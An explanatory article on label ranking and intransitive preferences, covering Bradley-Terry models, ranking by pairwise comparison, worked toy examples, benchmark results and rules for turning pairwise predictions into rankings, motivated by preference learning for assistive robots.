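# Label ranking and intransitive user preferences

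## What are label ranking and transitivity?

Label ranking is a machine learning task in which a program receives a description of a person or situation and predicts the order, from best to worst, of a fixed set of options for that person or situation. The task has recently come up in work on robots that help people with disabilities.

Suppose such a robot fetches plates and cups in the kitchen of a person who uses a wheelchair. Somebody has to decide how fast it moves, how often it announces what it is doing and how close it comes. A configuration is one complete setting of these behaviours, such as slow, talkative and distant. If each behaviour has three levels, there are 27 configurations, and the robot should use one that suits this user. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a user with a spinal cord injury, who may want the robot to keep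 its distance from the wheelchair and approach slowly so that they feel secure.

A common way to learn a user's preferences is to show them two configurations at a time and ask which is better. Shankar and colleagues object that this approach assumes transitivity, meaning that a user who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. They write that people often break this rule, and give the example of a user who likes a fast robot better than a slow one, and a silent robot better than a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. They say label ranking captures such cycles by "treating every comparison as an independent choice". Whether it does depends on what counts as a cycle and on the inputs and outputs of a label-ranking method.

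### Preferences, cycles and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as someone's evaluation of one thing relative to another. A preference relation collects these evaluations over a set of options. It is complete if, for every pair, the person either prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, for any options A, B and C, a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

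When a person is never indifferent between two options, every violation of transitivity is a cycle. If she prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, she must prefer C to A. Someone who can be indifferent might instead find A and C equally good, a milder violation that does not create a cycle of strict preferences.

The encyclopedia gives an example from Schumm (1987) of how a cycle could arise. Someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours tie. A different colour decides each comparison, and her three preferences form a cycle. The cycle depends on the ties, which require her to find the red ball in box 3 as good as each of the other two red balls, although she likes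 the one in box 1 better than the one in box 2.

In the startling robot example, by contrast, speed and talking interact, but the preferences described do not form a cycle. The user can prefer fast to slow when the robot talks, prefer silent to talkative when it is slow, and still rank all four combinations in a single order, with fast and silent last.

A utility function gives each option one number, and the person prefers whichever option has the larger number. Two lines show why it cannot produce a cycle:

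- If A beats B and B beats C, then u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C).
- For C to beat A as well, u(C) would have to be larger than u(A), which contradicts the first line.

Conversely, when the set of options is finite and the preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. One such function assigns each option the number of options that it is at least as good as. So for a list of 27 configurations, assuming a utility function is equivalent to assuming complete, transitive preferences. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so doubling them all leaves the preferences they represent unchanged.

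### When choices vary: the Bradley-Terry model

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Statisticians therefore work with probabilities, and write P(A over B) for the chance that a person picks A when the choice is between A and B. The best-known model of such choices goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its usual form in 1952. In the notation of a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each option i has a positive strength γᵢ, and

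P(A over B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the person picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C four times in five. Taking u = log γ turns the strengths into utilities, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

so that only the difference in utility between the two options counts. This is a utility function with noise added to the answers.

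Transitivity needs a new definition when choices are probabilistic. The weakest common definition is weak stochastic transitivity, which *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) traces to the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work. This definition requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is also at least 1/2. The Bradley-Terry model implies this property. In the model, P(A over B) is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), which is at least 1/2 exactly when γ_A ≥ γ_B. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then γ_A ≥ γ_B ≥ γ_C. Therefore γ_A ≥ γ_C, and P(A over C) is at least 1/2.

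The Bradley-Terry model implies more than weak stochastic transitivity. If P(A over B) = 0.7 and P(B over C) = 0.8, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(A over C) be at least 0.5. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists two stricter conditions. The moderate form requires P(A over C) to be at least the smaller of the two given probabilities, here 0.7, and the strong form requires it to be at least the larger, here 0.8. Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong form and also fixes P(A over C) exactly. The odds multiply, 7/3 times 4, so P(A over C) is about 0.90. An observed value of 0.82 would satisfy all three definitions of transitivity but still contradict the model.

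Fang and colleagues explain this rigidity by counting parameters. A table of choice probabilities for n options has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, one per pair, whereas a Bradley-Terry model has n − 1. For 27 configurations, the table has 351 and the model has 26. Having fewer parameters makes the model easy to fit, but it also prevents the model from representing some patterns. If someone usually picks rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, no set of strengths can reproduce those probabilities.

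All of these conditions concern probabilities, and single answers can still form a circle by chance. Suppose the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, and a person answers each of the three questions once, independently. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The opposite circle is equally likely, so the chance of a circle is about 18 percent, even though the person's underlying utilities are perfectly ordered. The "strict transitivity" that Shankar and colleagues find in pairwise methods therefore fairly describes the utilities inside a Bradley-Terry model, but not the answers that the model can accept as data. Asking people to compare pairs does not by itself assume anything about transitivity.

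### Label ranking as a learning problem

So far there has been one person and one set of options. Label ranking adds a description of the person or the situation, and the aim is to predict an ordering from that description. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2008), in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, define the problem with these ingredients:

- A space X of instances. An instance x is a person or a situation, usually in the form of a list of features, such as age, diagnosis and type of wheelchair.
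- A finite set of labels L = {λ₁, …, λₘ}, the same for every instance. For the robot, the labels could be its 27 configurations.
- Training data: instances x₁, …, xₙ, and for each of them some pairwise preferences of the form "for xₖ, λᵢ is better than λⱼ".
- The thing to learn: a function that takes any instance in X, including one that was not in the training data, and returns a ranking of all m labels.

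The word "label" comes from classification, the more familiar task of assigning each instance to a single class. Classification is a special case of label ranking. If the correct class for an instance is λ₁, we know that λ₁ ranks above each of the other m − 1 labels, but not how those others compare.

The training preferences can be incomplete. One person may have compared only two configurations, and another a hundred pairs. Hüllermeier and colleagues also allow for preferences that conflict because of errors in observation, but they assume that a true ranking exists. The output is also a ranking by the definition of the task, and a ranking runs from first to last, so it cannot contain a cycle.

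*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines probabilistic label ranking, a newer variant in which the function returns a probability for every possible ranking. For a listener and the labels rock, pop and classical, it returns probabilities for six rankings. With ten labels, there are more than 3.6 million. Uncertainty between rankings is different from a cycle, because each ranking is itself transitive.

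Label ranking is easy to confuse with object ranking, which Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in their introduction to *Preference Learning*, treat as a separate task. In object ranking, the things to be ordered have features, and the program learns a function that can order any set of them, including things that were not in its training data. The standard example is web search, where the program uses each page's words and links to order pages that did not exist when it was trained. In label ranking, the features describe the person or situation, and the options are only names on a fixed list. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's example is a program that orders a fixed set of types of holiday apartment for a customer, using demographic data.

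An object ranker given the speed and distance of each of the robot's configurations can apply what it learns about one slow configuration to another. A plain label ranker can't do this because it treats "slow, silent, close" and "slow, silent, distant" as unrelated labels, but it can use the fact that two users have similar injuries.

### Two routes: scores or pairs

Both tasks allow two ways of modelling preferences. The first is to learn utility functions. In label ranking, this means learning one function per label, where fᵢ(x) is the utility of label λᵢ for instance x, and sorting the labels by utility. Training data rarely contain the utilities, so each observed preference for λᵢ over λⱼ becomes a constraint, fᵢ(x) > fⱼ(x), and the learner looks for functions that satisfy as many constraints as possible. The second is to learn the comparisons directly, with a separate prediction for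 each pair of labels.

| | Score each option | Compare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Object ranking | one function from an object's features to a number | one function that takes two objects and predicts the better one |
| Label ranking | m functions of the instance, one per label | m(m − 1)/2 functions of the instance, one per pair of labels |

The bottom right-hand cell is ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC), the method that Hüllermeier and colleagues develop and that Shankar and colleagues mean by label ranking. The cell to its left is also label ranking, but the argument about utility functions applies in full there, because m scores can only yield a transitive order for any given instance. Any freedom from transitivity can therefore come only from the pairwise method and is not a property of label ranking in general.

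Hüllermeier and colleagues have other reasons for preferring pairs. People find it hard to put numbers on how much they like something and to keep to the same scale from one item to the next, and two people's scales may not match. Comparisons avoid these problems. It is also typically easier for a program to learn which of two labels is better than to learn a score for each. Pairwise preferences are more general than scores, because any set of scores determines a set of pairwise preferences, but some sets of pairwise preferences correspond to no set of scores.

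### Learning across people and asking one person

*Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2003), which introduced the pairwise method, distinguishes its problem from another that often goes by a similar name. Its own problem is to learn a function that assigns preferences to a new computer user, customer or patient, given some of the preferences of many others. The other problem, preference elicitation in the narrow sense, is to learn about a single individual, whom the program can ask specific questions. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier noted that the main difficulty there is choosing the questions so that a small number of them gives a good approximation of what the person wants.

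The two problems use different data. A label ranker that learns across people gets its comparisons from the people in the training set, so it needs a new user's features but no comparisons from that user. It also needs enough other people to learn from, and features that are related to what people like. Elicitation requires no other people and no user features, but every comparison has to come from the user, who may tire.

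*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) describes a clear case of elicitation. Users ranked sets of robot behaviours, and the study split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which a behaviour's utility depended on its features. This produced a utility function for each user, so it is object ranking by scores, with one person as the source of the data. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's 2003 examples of narrow elicitation are similar because they also learn one preference function over objects.

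Shankar and colleagues asked users with paralysis to compare pairs of configurations and called the procedure label ranking, but these users were also answering for themselves. The name could still fit if the instances were situations. One user might prefer a slow robot when it approaches her and a fast one when it drives to the counter, and a program could learn from her answers in some situations to predict her ranking in others. That would be label ranking with all the training data coming from one person. It would require describing the situations by features and testing the program on situations she had not been asked about. Recording her answer to every pair in every situation involves no prediction, so it is not label ranking in either the 2003 or the 2008 sense.

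## How does label ranking treat each comparison as an independent choice?

Ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC) trains a separate classifier for each pair of labels. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to choose between outcomes, here "A is better" and "B is better". RPC treats comparisons as independent in the sense that it trains the A–B classifier only on people's preferences between A and B, not on their preferences between A and C or between B and C. As a result, the predictions for one person can form a cycle even when nobody in the training data has cyclic preferences.

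### Splitting the data into pairs

The idea comes from ordinary classification. To tell ten kinds of object apart, a program can train one classifier for each of the 45 pairs of kinds, let every classifier vote, and choose the kind with the most votes. Hüllermeier and colleagues extend this to rankings of m labels, in four steps:

1. Number the labels and set up an empty training set for every pair, which makes m(m − 1)/2 sets, or 351 for the robot's 27 configurations.
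2. Go through the recorded preferences. For each one, add the person's features to the set for that pair, with the answer 1 if the preferred label has the lower number and 0 if it has the higher. Someone with no recorded preference between two labels adds nothing to that pair's set.
3. Train a classifier Mᵢⱼ on each set. Any method of two-way classification will do, such as logistic regression or a decision tree.
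4. For a new person x, run all the classifiers and enter their outputs in a preference matrix R, where R(λᵢ, λⱼ) is the predicted degree to which x prefers λᵢ to λⱼ.

The outputs can be zeros and ones, or numbers in between that serve as probabilities. Each classifier fills two entries of the matrix. If M₁₂(x) = 0.7, then R(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.7 and R(λ₂, λ₁) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the program cannot predict both that x prefers λ₁ to λ₂ and λ₂ to λ₁. No such rule links the entries for three different pairs. A separate procedure, usually a form of voting, then turns the matrix into a ranking.

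The recorded preferences can contain a cycle. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier require only that nobody in the data prefers label A to label B and also B to A. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each preference goes into a different classifier's training set, and all three classifiers train as usual.

Splitting rankings into pairs also helps because whole rankings rarely repeat. *Preference rules for label ranking* (Rebelo de Sá, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset in which 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten types of sushi and produced more than 4,900 different rankings. A program that treated each ranking as a separate class would have about one example per class. Any one pair of sushi types, though, has only two possible orders, and thousands of people gave one or the other. Still, in 2019 Rebelo de Sá and colleagues knew of no published method that predicted these rankings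 with high accuracy from people's demographic data.

### A cycle that nobody reported

Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrate the training with a small invented dataset. Each instance has three features, A1, A2 and A3, each 0 or 1, and the labels are a, b and c. They mention eight training examples in the text but list seven in the figure. In the table below, the last three columns are the training sets for the three pairs of labels. A 1 means the first label in the pair ranks higher for that instance, and a dash means the instance is not in the set.

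| A1, A2, A3 | Recorded preferences | a or b? | b or c? | a or c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | a over b, b over c | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1, 1, 0 | a over b, c over b | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1, 0, 1 | b over a | 0 | – | – |
| 1, 0, 0 | b over a, a over c | 0 | – | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | c over a | – | – | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | c over b, c over a | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | a over c | – | – | 1 |

Three simple rules that a program could learn from these sets are:

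- a over b if A2 = 1, and otherwise b over a;
- b over c if A3 = 1, and otherwise c over b;
- a over c if A1 = 1 or A3 = 1, and otherwise c over a.

The rules reproduce all eleven recorded preferences. Hüllermeier and colleagues then apply them to a new instance, (0, 0, 1). A2 is 0, so b beats a, and A3 is 1, so a and b both beat c. The ranking is therefore b, a, c. The figure shows a, b, c, which must be a slip, because that order would need A2 = 1.

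For the instance (1, 0, 0), the rules give b over a, c over b and a over c, which is a cycle. This instance is the only one of the eight possible inputs that produces a cycle.

This input is also in the training data, where the person's recorded preferences are b over a and a over c. These preferences contain no cycle and fit the ranking b, a, c. The person never compared b with c. The prediction of c over b comes from the rule for that pair, which was learned from three examples that all have A2 = 1. This person has A2 = 0, so the prediction is a guess about a kind of person missing from those examples.

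A different rule, "b over c if A3 = 1 or A2 = 0", fits the three training examples for b and c equally well, and with it none of the eight inputs leads to a cycle. If we assume that people's preferences are transitive, the preferences between a and b and between a and c favour this second rule, but RPC doesn't use them when it trains the b–c classifier.

A cycle in the preference matrix can occur because the person has cyclic preferences or because one of the classifiers is wrong about one of their preferences. The matrix looks the same in both cases. To find out which is true for the person with features (1, 0, 0), we can ask them whether they prefer b or c.

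### Methods that learn a score for each label

Hüllermeier and colleagues compare RPC with two methods that learn a utility function for every label and so cannot produce a cycle.

Constraint classification, which Har-Peled and colleagues introduced in 2002, gives each label λᵢ a list of weights αᵢ, one weight per feature. The label's score is the weighted sum of the features, fᵢ(x) = αᵢ · x. A preference for λᵢ over λⱼ then means

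αᵢ · x − αⱼ · x > 0.

The method turns all these constraints into one large classification problem. It joins the weights of all m labels into a single long list, α. For each preference it builds an equally long list z, which has x in the block that belongs to λᵢ, −x in the block that belongs to λⱼ, and zeros everywhere else. In the toy example, the preference of (1, 0, 0) for b over a becomes

z = (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

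Multiplying z by α gives αᵢ · x − αⱼ · x, so the constraint holds when the product is positive. The program adds z as a positive example and −z as a negative one, and looks for a single α that separates the positives from the negatives. An online version goes through the constraints one at a time and, whenever one fails, adjusts the weights of its two labels.

Log-linear models, from Dekel and colleagues, score each label with a weighted sum of simpler scoring functions. With the simplest choice of those functions, the scores have the same form as in constraint classification, but the models are trained with boosting, which reduces the ranking error step by step by reweighting the examples that the current model gets wrong.

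Scores of this kind can fit the toy data too. One solution, with a constant term added to each score, is

- f_a = 2·A1 + 2·A3 − 1
- f_b = 2·A1 − 4·A2 + 2·A3 + 1
- f_c = 0

These scores satisfy all eleven recorded preferences. For (1, 0, 0) they are 1 for a, 3 for b and 0 for c, so the ranking is b, a, c. Any scores that fit this person's two recorded preferences must also put b above c. A method based on scores therefore infers the missing preference by assuming transitivity. This helps if the person prefers b to c, but if they prefer c to b, no scores can match all three preferences, however much data the program has.

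With linear models, one can write down exactly what RPC leaves out. In constraint classification, the weights that decide between a and c are α_a − α_c, and

α_a − α_c = (α_a − α_b) + (α_b − α_c).

The weights for any two of the pairs therefore fix the weights for the remaining pair. RPC with linear classifiers learns weights for each pair without requiring them to add up in this way. This gives it more freedom to represent real cycles, but also to make mistakes like the one in the toy example.

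### Accuracy and computing cost

Hüllermeier and colleagues tested the methods on ten datasets with complete rankings. Five of these began as ordinary classification problems about irises, wines, pieces of glass, spoken vowels and vehicle outlines. To turn them into ranking problems, the researchers trained a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) and ordered the classes for each example from most to least probable. The other five datasets concern 2,465 yeast genes. Their labels are points in time during an experiment, and the task is to use a description of a gene to rank those times by how active the gene was.

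All the methods used linear models to keep the comparison fair. RPC used logistic regression for each pair of labels. The table gives average results over five repeats of ten-fold cross-validation. Accuracy is Kendall's tau, the share of label pairs that the predicted ranking puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Tau is 1 for a perfect prediction, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for guessing.

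| Dataset | Labels | Tau: RPC | Tau: constraint classification (online) | Tau: log-linear | Training time in seconds, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 3 | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.83 |
| wine | 3 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.58 |
| glass | 6 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.13 / 0.61 / 1.5 |
| vowel | 11 | 0.647 | 0.623 | 0.601 | 0.93 / 12 / 36 |
| vehicle | 4 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.770 | 0.44 / 1.8 / 2.2 |
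| yeast, spo | 11 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 11 / 344 / 62 |
| yeast, heat | 6 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 3.1 / 61 / 17 |
| yeast, dtt | 4 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.167 | 1.2 / 20 / 2.5 |
| yeast, cold | 4 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.209 | 1.2 / 21 / 3.0 |
| yeast, diau | 7 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.321 | 4.3 / 84 / 27 |

RPC has the highest accuracy on six datasets, but its lead over online constraint classification is often tiny. On the yeast data the two never differ by more than 0.006, far less than the variation between test runs. Every method also ranked the yeast data poorly. A tau of 0.14 means only 57 percent of pairs were in the right order. Hüllermeier and colleagues reasonably conclude that RPC and online constraint classification are about equally accurate.

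The results are clearer for speed, with RPC training fastest on nine of the ten datasets. On the largest yeast problem, RPC took 11 seconds, online constraint classification took almost six minutes, and the original version of constraint classification, with a support vector machine, took more than seven days.

None of this is evidence about people with cyclic preferences. The instances were flowers, genes and the like, and every training example came with a complete ranking, so the data had no cycles for RPC to capture. The first test of the method had no cycles either, because Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier simulated agents that ranked their possible actions by expected utility. RPC predicted those rankings well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 for five actions and 0.97 for twenty when the training data were complete.

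RPC trains hundreds of classifiers faster than constraint classification trains one, because each of RPC's training sets is small. Suppose n people have expressed d preferences each, on average. RPC distributes these n × d preferences over its training sets, and since a person has at most one preference per pair, no set has more than n examples. If the time to train a classifier on n examples grows like nᵃ, the total for RPC grows like d × nᵃ. Constraint classification makes two examples out of each preference and puts them all in one set, so its time grows like (2dn)ᵃ.

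For example, suppose 100 people have each compared all 351 pairs of robot configurations, and training time grows with the square of the number of examples (a = 2). RPC needs 351 × 100², or about 3.5 million steps. Constraint classification needs 70,200², or about 4.9 billion, which is 1,400 times as many, and its examples are also 27 times as long. RPC's advantage mostly depends on a being larger than 1. The calculation covers only computing time, not the effort of getting 351 answers from each person.

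RPC needs more storage than methods that learn one scoring function per label. With ten features and a constant term, 351 linear classifiers have 3,861 weights, whereas 27 scoring functions have 297. RPC must also run every classifier for each new person, and on the largest yeast problem its predictions took 91 milliseconds, compared with about 1 for online constraint classification and 10 for the log-linear model. The extra storage and time hardly matter for a few dozen labels, but they grow with the square of the number of labels, and a thousand labels would need 499,500 classifiers.

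### Label ranking in 2025 and 2026

Much of the research after RPC developed methods that don't split the problem into pairs. *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking* (Korba, Garcia and d'Alché-Buc, 2018) describes a large body of work that adapts nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees, which predict a ranking from the rankings of similar instances. These methods usually train on rankings, which can't represent a cycle in a person's preferences.

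One of the methods that Korba and colleagues propose predicts preferences between pairs of labels but always returns a transitive ranking. It writes each ranking as a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pair of labels, and learns to predict the whole list at once. The predicted list may not correspond to any ranking, so the method then searches for the ranking whose list is closest to it. For any three labels, the search requires the entries for "i over j", "j over k" and "k over i" to add up to between −1 and 1. In a cycle, all three entries would have the same sign and the sum would be 3 or −3, so the requirement excludes all cycles and nothing else. The search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but it is manageable when there are few labels.

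More recently, attention has shifted to rankings with ties. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, doubt that users can always say which of two films is better, and study methods that can give several labels the same rank. Many of these methods still predict a matrix of pairwise probabilities first, but the matrix doesn't have to come from separate classifiers. Wang and colleagues used a single decision tree in their experiments. Allowing ties relaxes the assumption that people strictly prefer one of any two labels, but not the assumption that their preferences are transitive.

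The pairwise approach remains in use. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) breaks label ranking into yes-or-no questions such as "do you prefer λᵢ over λⱼ?" and approximates a neural network's answers with logical rules that a person can read. It uses one model for each user, whereas RPC uses one for each pair of labels.

Thies and colleagues used RPC as one of the standard methods in their 2026 study of probabilistic label ranking. Their version trains a decision tree for each pair and then adjusts its outputs to work better as probabilities. They tested whether the methods are calibrated. For example, if a calibrated method predicts rock over pop with probability 0.7 for a group of people, about 70 percent of them prefer rock. For pairs, RPC was the best calibrated method on most datasets. It did better than a neural network that learned a score for each label under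 the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

Thies and colleagues also converted RPC's pairwise probabilities into Plackett-Luce scores, and calibration became poor. A Plackett-Luce model can fail to fit people whose preferences are perfectly transitive, so this doesn't show that the pairwise predictions contained real preferences that no set of scores can represent. Cycles are also an unlikely explanation because both real-world datasets entered the study as rankings. One has 602 rankings of 15 films, made by sorting the films by each viewer's star ratings, and the other has 170 rankings of six German political parties. Unlike the data in the 2008 tests, these are preferences of real people.

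## What happens to a cycle when the ranking is built?

The second stage of RPC turns the preference matrix into a ranking. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so if the matrix has one, the ranking must contradict at least one of the predicted preferences.

Suppose a robot bringing someone a cup can put it on the table (A), put it on the wheelchair's tray (B) or hold it out until the person takes it (C). For a new user, the three classifiers predict P(A over B) = 0.9, P(B over C) = 0.8 and P(C over A) = 0.6. All three probabilities are above 1/2, so the predicted preferences form a cycle.

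### Adding up the votes

RPC usually scores each label by the sum of its row in the preference matrix,

S(λᵢ) = Σ R(λᵢ, λⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i,

and sorts the labels by score. Each entry counts as a fraction of a vote.

| | over A | over B | over C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |

The output is the ranking A, B, C. It puts A above C, although the classifier for that pair predicted a preference for C, and the output doesn't show the conflict. Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained classifiers can produce an intransitive matrix, but write that this is "not a problem" because the ranking stage converts it into a total order. That is reasonable if every person has a true ranking, as they assume. But if this user really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the classifiers were right about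 all three pairs and the ranking stage introduces an error.

It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether the user's preferences formed a cycle. Take a second user with P(A over B) = 0.65, P(B over C) = 0.55 and P(C over A) = 0.35. These preferences are transitive, but the scores are again 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The first user's probabilities are each 0.25 higher, but every label gains 0.25 in one of its comparisons and loses 0.25 in the other, so the sums stay the same. If all three probabilities around the cycle are 0.6, every label scores 1.0, as it would for a user with no preferences, and the program has to break the tie arbitrarily.

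Voting can also overrule more preferences than necessary. Reversing one preference is enough to break a cycle of three. But if P(A over B) = 0.8, P(B over C) = 0.6 and P(C over A) = 0.55, the scores are 1.25 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.95 for C. The ranking is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three predictions.

Voting can even overrule a preference when there is no cycle. An example in Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's *ECML/PKDD-2010 Tutorial on Preference Learning* (2010) has four labels, and its pairwise preferences all agree with the ranking B, D, A, C. The scores are 2.3 for B, 1.5 for A, 1.4 for D and 0.8 for C, so voting puts A above D, although D beats A with probability 0.6. A makes up for that loss by doing better than D against the other two labels. A beats B with probability 0.3, compared with 0.1 for D, and beats C with probability 0.8, compared with 0.7 for D.

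### What voting optimises

Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that voting is the best possible rule for one measure of error. For each label, take the difference between its predicted and true positions, square it, and add up the squares. Spearman's rank correlation is a rescaled version of this total. The theorem assumes that a person with features x has each possible ranking with some probability, and that the classifiers give the correct pairwise probabilities. Sorting by votes then minimises the expected squared error. The proof has three steps:

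1. A label's position is 1 plus the number of labels above it. Its expected position is therefore 1 + Σ P(λⱼ over λᵢ), which equals m − S(λᵢ). Sorting by votes, from most to fewest, is the same as sorting by expected position.
2. If we predict position t for a label with expected position e, the expected squared error is the variance of its true position plus (t − e)². The prediction affects only the second term.
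3. The sum of the (t − e)² terms is smallest when the predicted positions are in the same order as the expected ones.

Hüllermeier and colleagues call the assumption of correct probabilities "relatively strong". The probabilities can be wrong even when the classifiers learn their data perfectly, because people may not report a random selection of their preferences. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an example with three options of strengths 14, 5 and 1, where each person reveals only how their top two compare. The second option beats the third 83 percent of the time, but wins only 56 percent of the reported comparisons between them. In this example, the votes still rank the options in the same order.

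The theorem doesn't apply to the cup example, because no probability distribution over rankings can produce 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 around a cycle. These numbers violate the triangle condition, which the next section explains. A cycle with three probabilities of 0.6 is possible, though. Every label then has an expected position of 2, so all six rankings have the same expected error and a tie is the right result.

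### Borda and Kemeny

Voting in RPC is closely related to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century election rule. Each voter ranks m options and gives m − 1 points to the best, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0, so an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Its average number of points per voter is therefore the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of voters who rank it above that rival. The RPC score is the same sum with probabilities in place of shares of voters.

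RPC also inherits a well-known weakness of the Borda count: an option can win every pairwise comparison and still not come first. Suppose 60 percent of people with certain features rank the options A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, and B always beats C. The scores are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B comes first. B is never worse than second, whereas A comes last for 40 percent of people, so B, A, C is a sensible prediction if large errors in position matter a lot. A robot that will use only the top option might do better with A, the favourite of 60 percent.

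The main alternative is a Kemeny ranking, which minimises the expected number of pairs in the wrong order, the error that Kendall's tau measures. This expected error is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the person prefers the lower-ranked label. In the cup example, it is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9 for A, B, C and 1.3 for the next best ranking, C, A, B, so the Kemeny ranking is the same as the one from voting. In the 60–40 example, the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, with an expected error of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for B, A, C. An option that wins every comparison always comes first in a Kemeny ranking, because moving it to the top can only reduce the expected error.

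Since RPC's two stages are separate, a program can switch from voting to Kemeny without retraining any classifiers. The obstacle is computing time, because finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, as is the search in Korba and colleagues' method. With three labels, there are only six rankings to check. The robot's 27 configurations have about 10²⁸, too many to list, but a program can find the best order of each subset of labels from the best orders of smaller subsets. There are 134 million subsets, which a computer can handle.

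Approximate methods exist for larger problems. Grbovic, Djuric and Vucetic (2013), in *Multi-Prototype Label Ranking with Novel Pairwise-to-Total-Rank Aggregation*, propose one called TOUGH for matrices that may contain cycles. It builds the ranking one label at a time. At each step it finds the strongest remaining preference, takes the preferred label, tries it in every position in the list so far, and keeps the position that agrees best with the matrix. In the cup example it starts with A, because 0.9 is the largest entry. It then places B after A and tries C in all three positions. Putting C last gives an agreement of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for first and 0.6 for the middle, so the result is again A, B, C.

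Grbovic and colleagues prove that TOUGH always achieves at least half of the best possible agreement. This guarantee is weak, because for any ranking, either it or its reverse does the same. TOUGH did much better in their tests on 10,000 random matrices. With ten labels, it came within about 3 percent of the optimum, while voting fell more than 10 percent short. But the entries were uniformly random, so a quarter of all triples of labels formed cycles, and trained classifiers probably produce far fewer. Grbovic and colleagues also report that replacing voting with TOUGH greatly improved RPC in preliminary tests, but they give no figures. Their error measure, the number of pairs in the wrong order, favours TOUGH over voting.

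All these rules still output a ranking, but HodgeRank, one of the rules that Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues compare, can also measure how poorly the ranking scores fit the user's preferences. It converts each probability to log odds, which for the cup example are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41 around the cycle, then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit these numbers. The scores are 0.60 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.33 for C, so the ranking is again A, B, C. The differences between scores fall short of the log odds by about 1.33 for every pair in the cycle, compared with only 0.07 for the transitive user with the same vote totals. A program could report this shortfall along with the ranking to warn that the underlying preferences conflict.

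### Leaving pairs undecided

Another approach is to let the program abstain. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Partial Orders*, predict a partial order, which is transitive and free of cycles like a ranking but may leave some pairs of labels incomparable. The method works as follows:

1. Train several rankers, each on a different random resample of the training data.
2. For a new person, let P(a over b) be the share of these rankers that put a above b. Probabilities from pairwise classifiers can also serve here directly.
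3. Choose a threshold and keep only the preferences that reach it.
4. Add any preference that follows by transitivity from those kept.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which the result has no cycles.

A threshold above 1/2 is not always enough to prevent cycles. If three rankers return the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a share of 2/3. Preventing this cycle requires a threshold higher than 2/3, which leaves no preferences.

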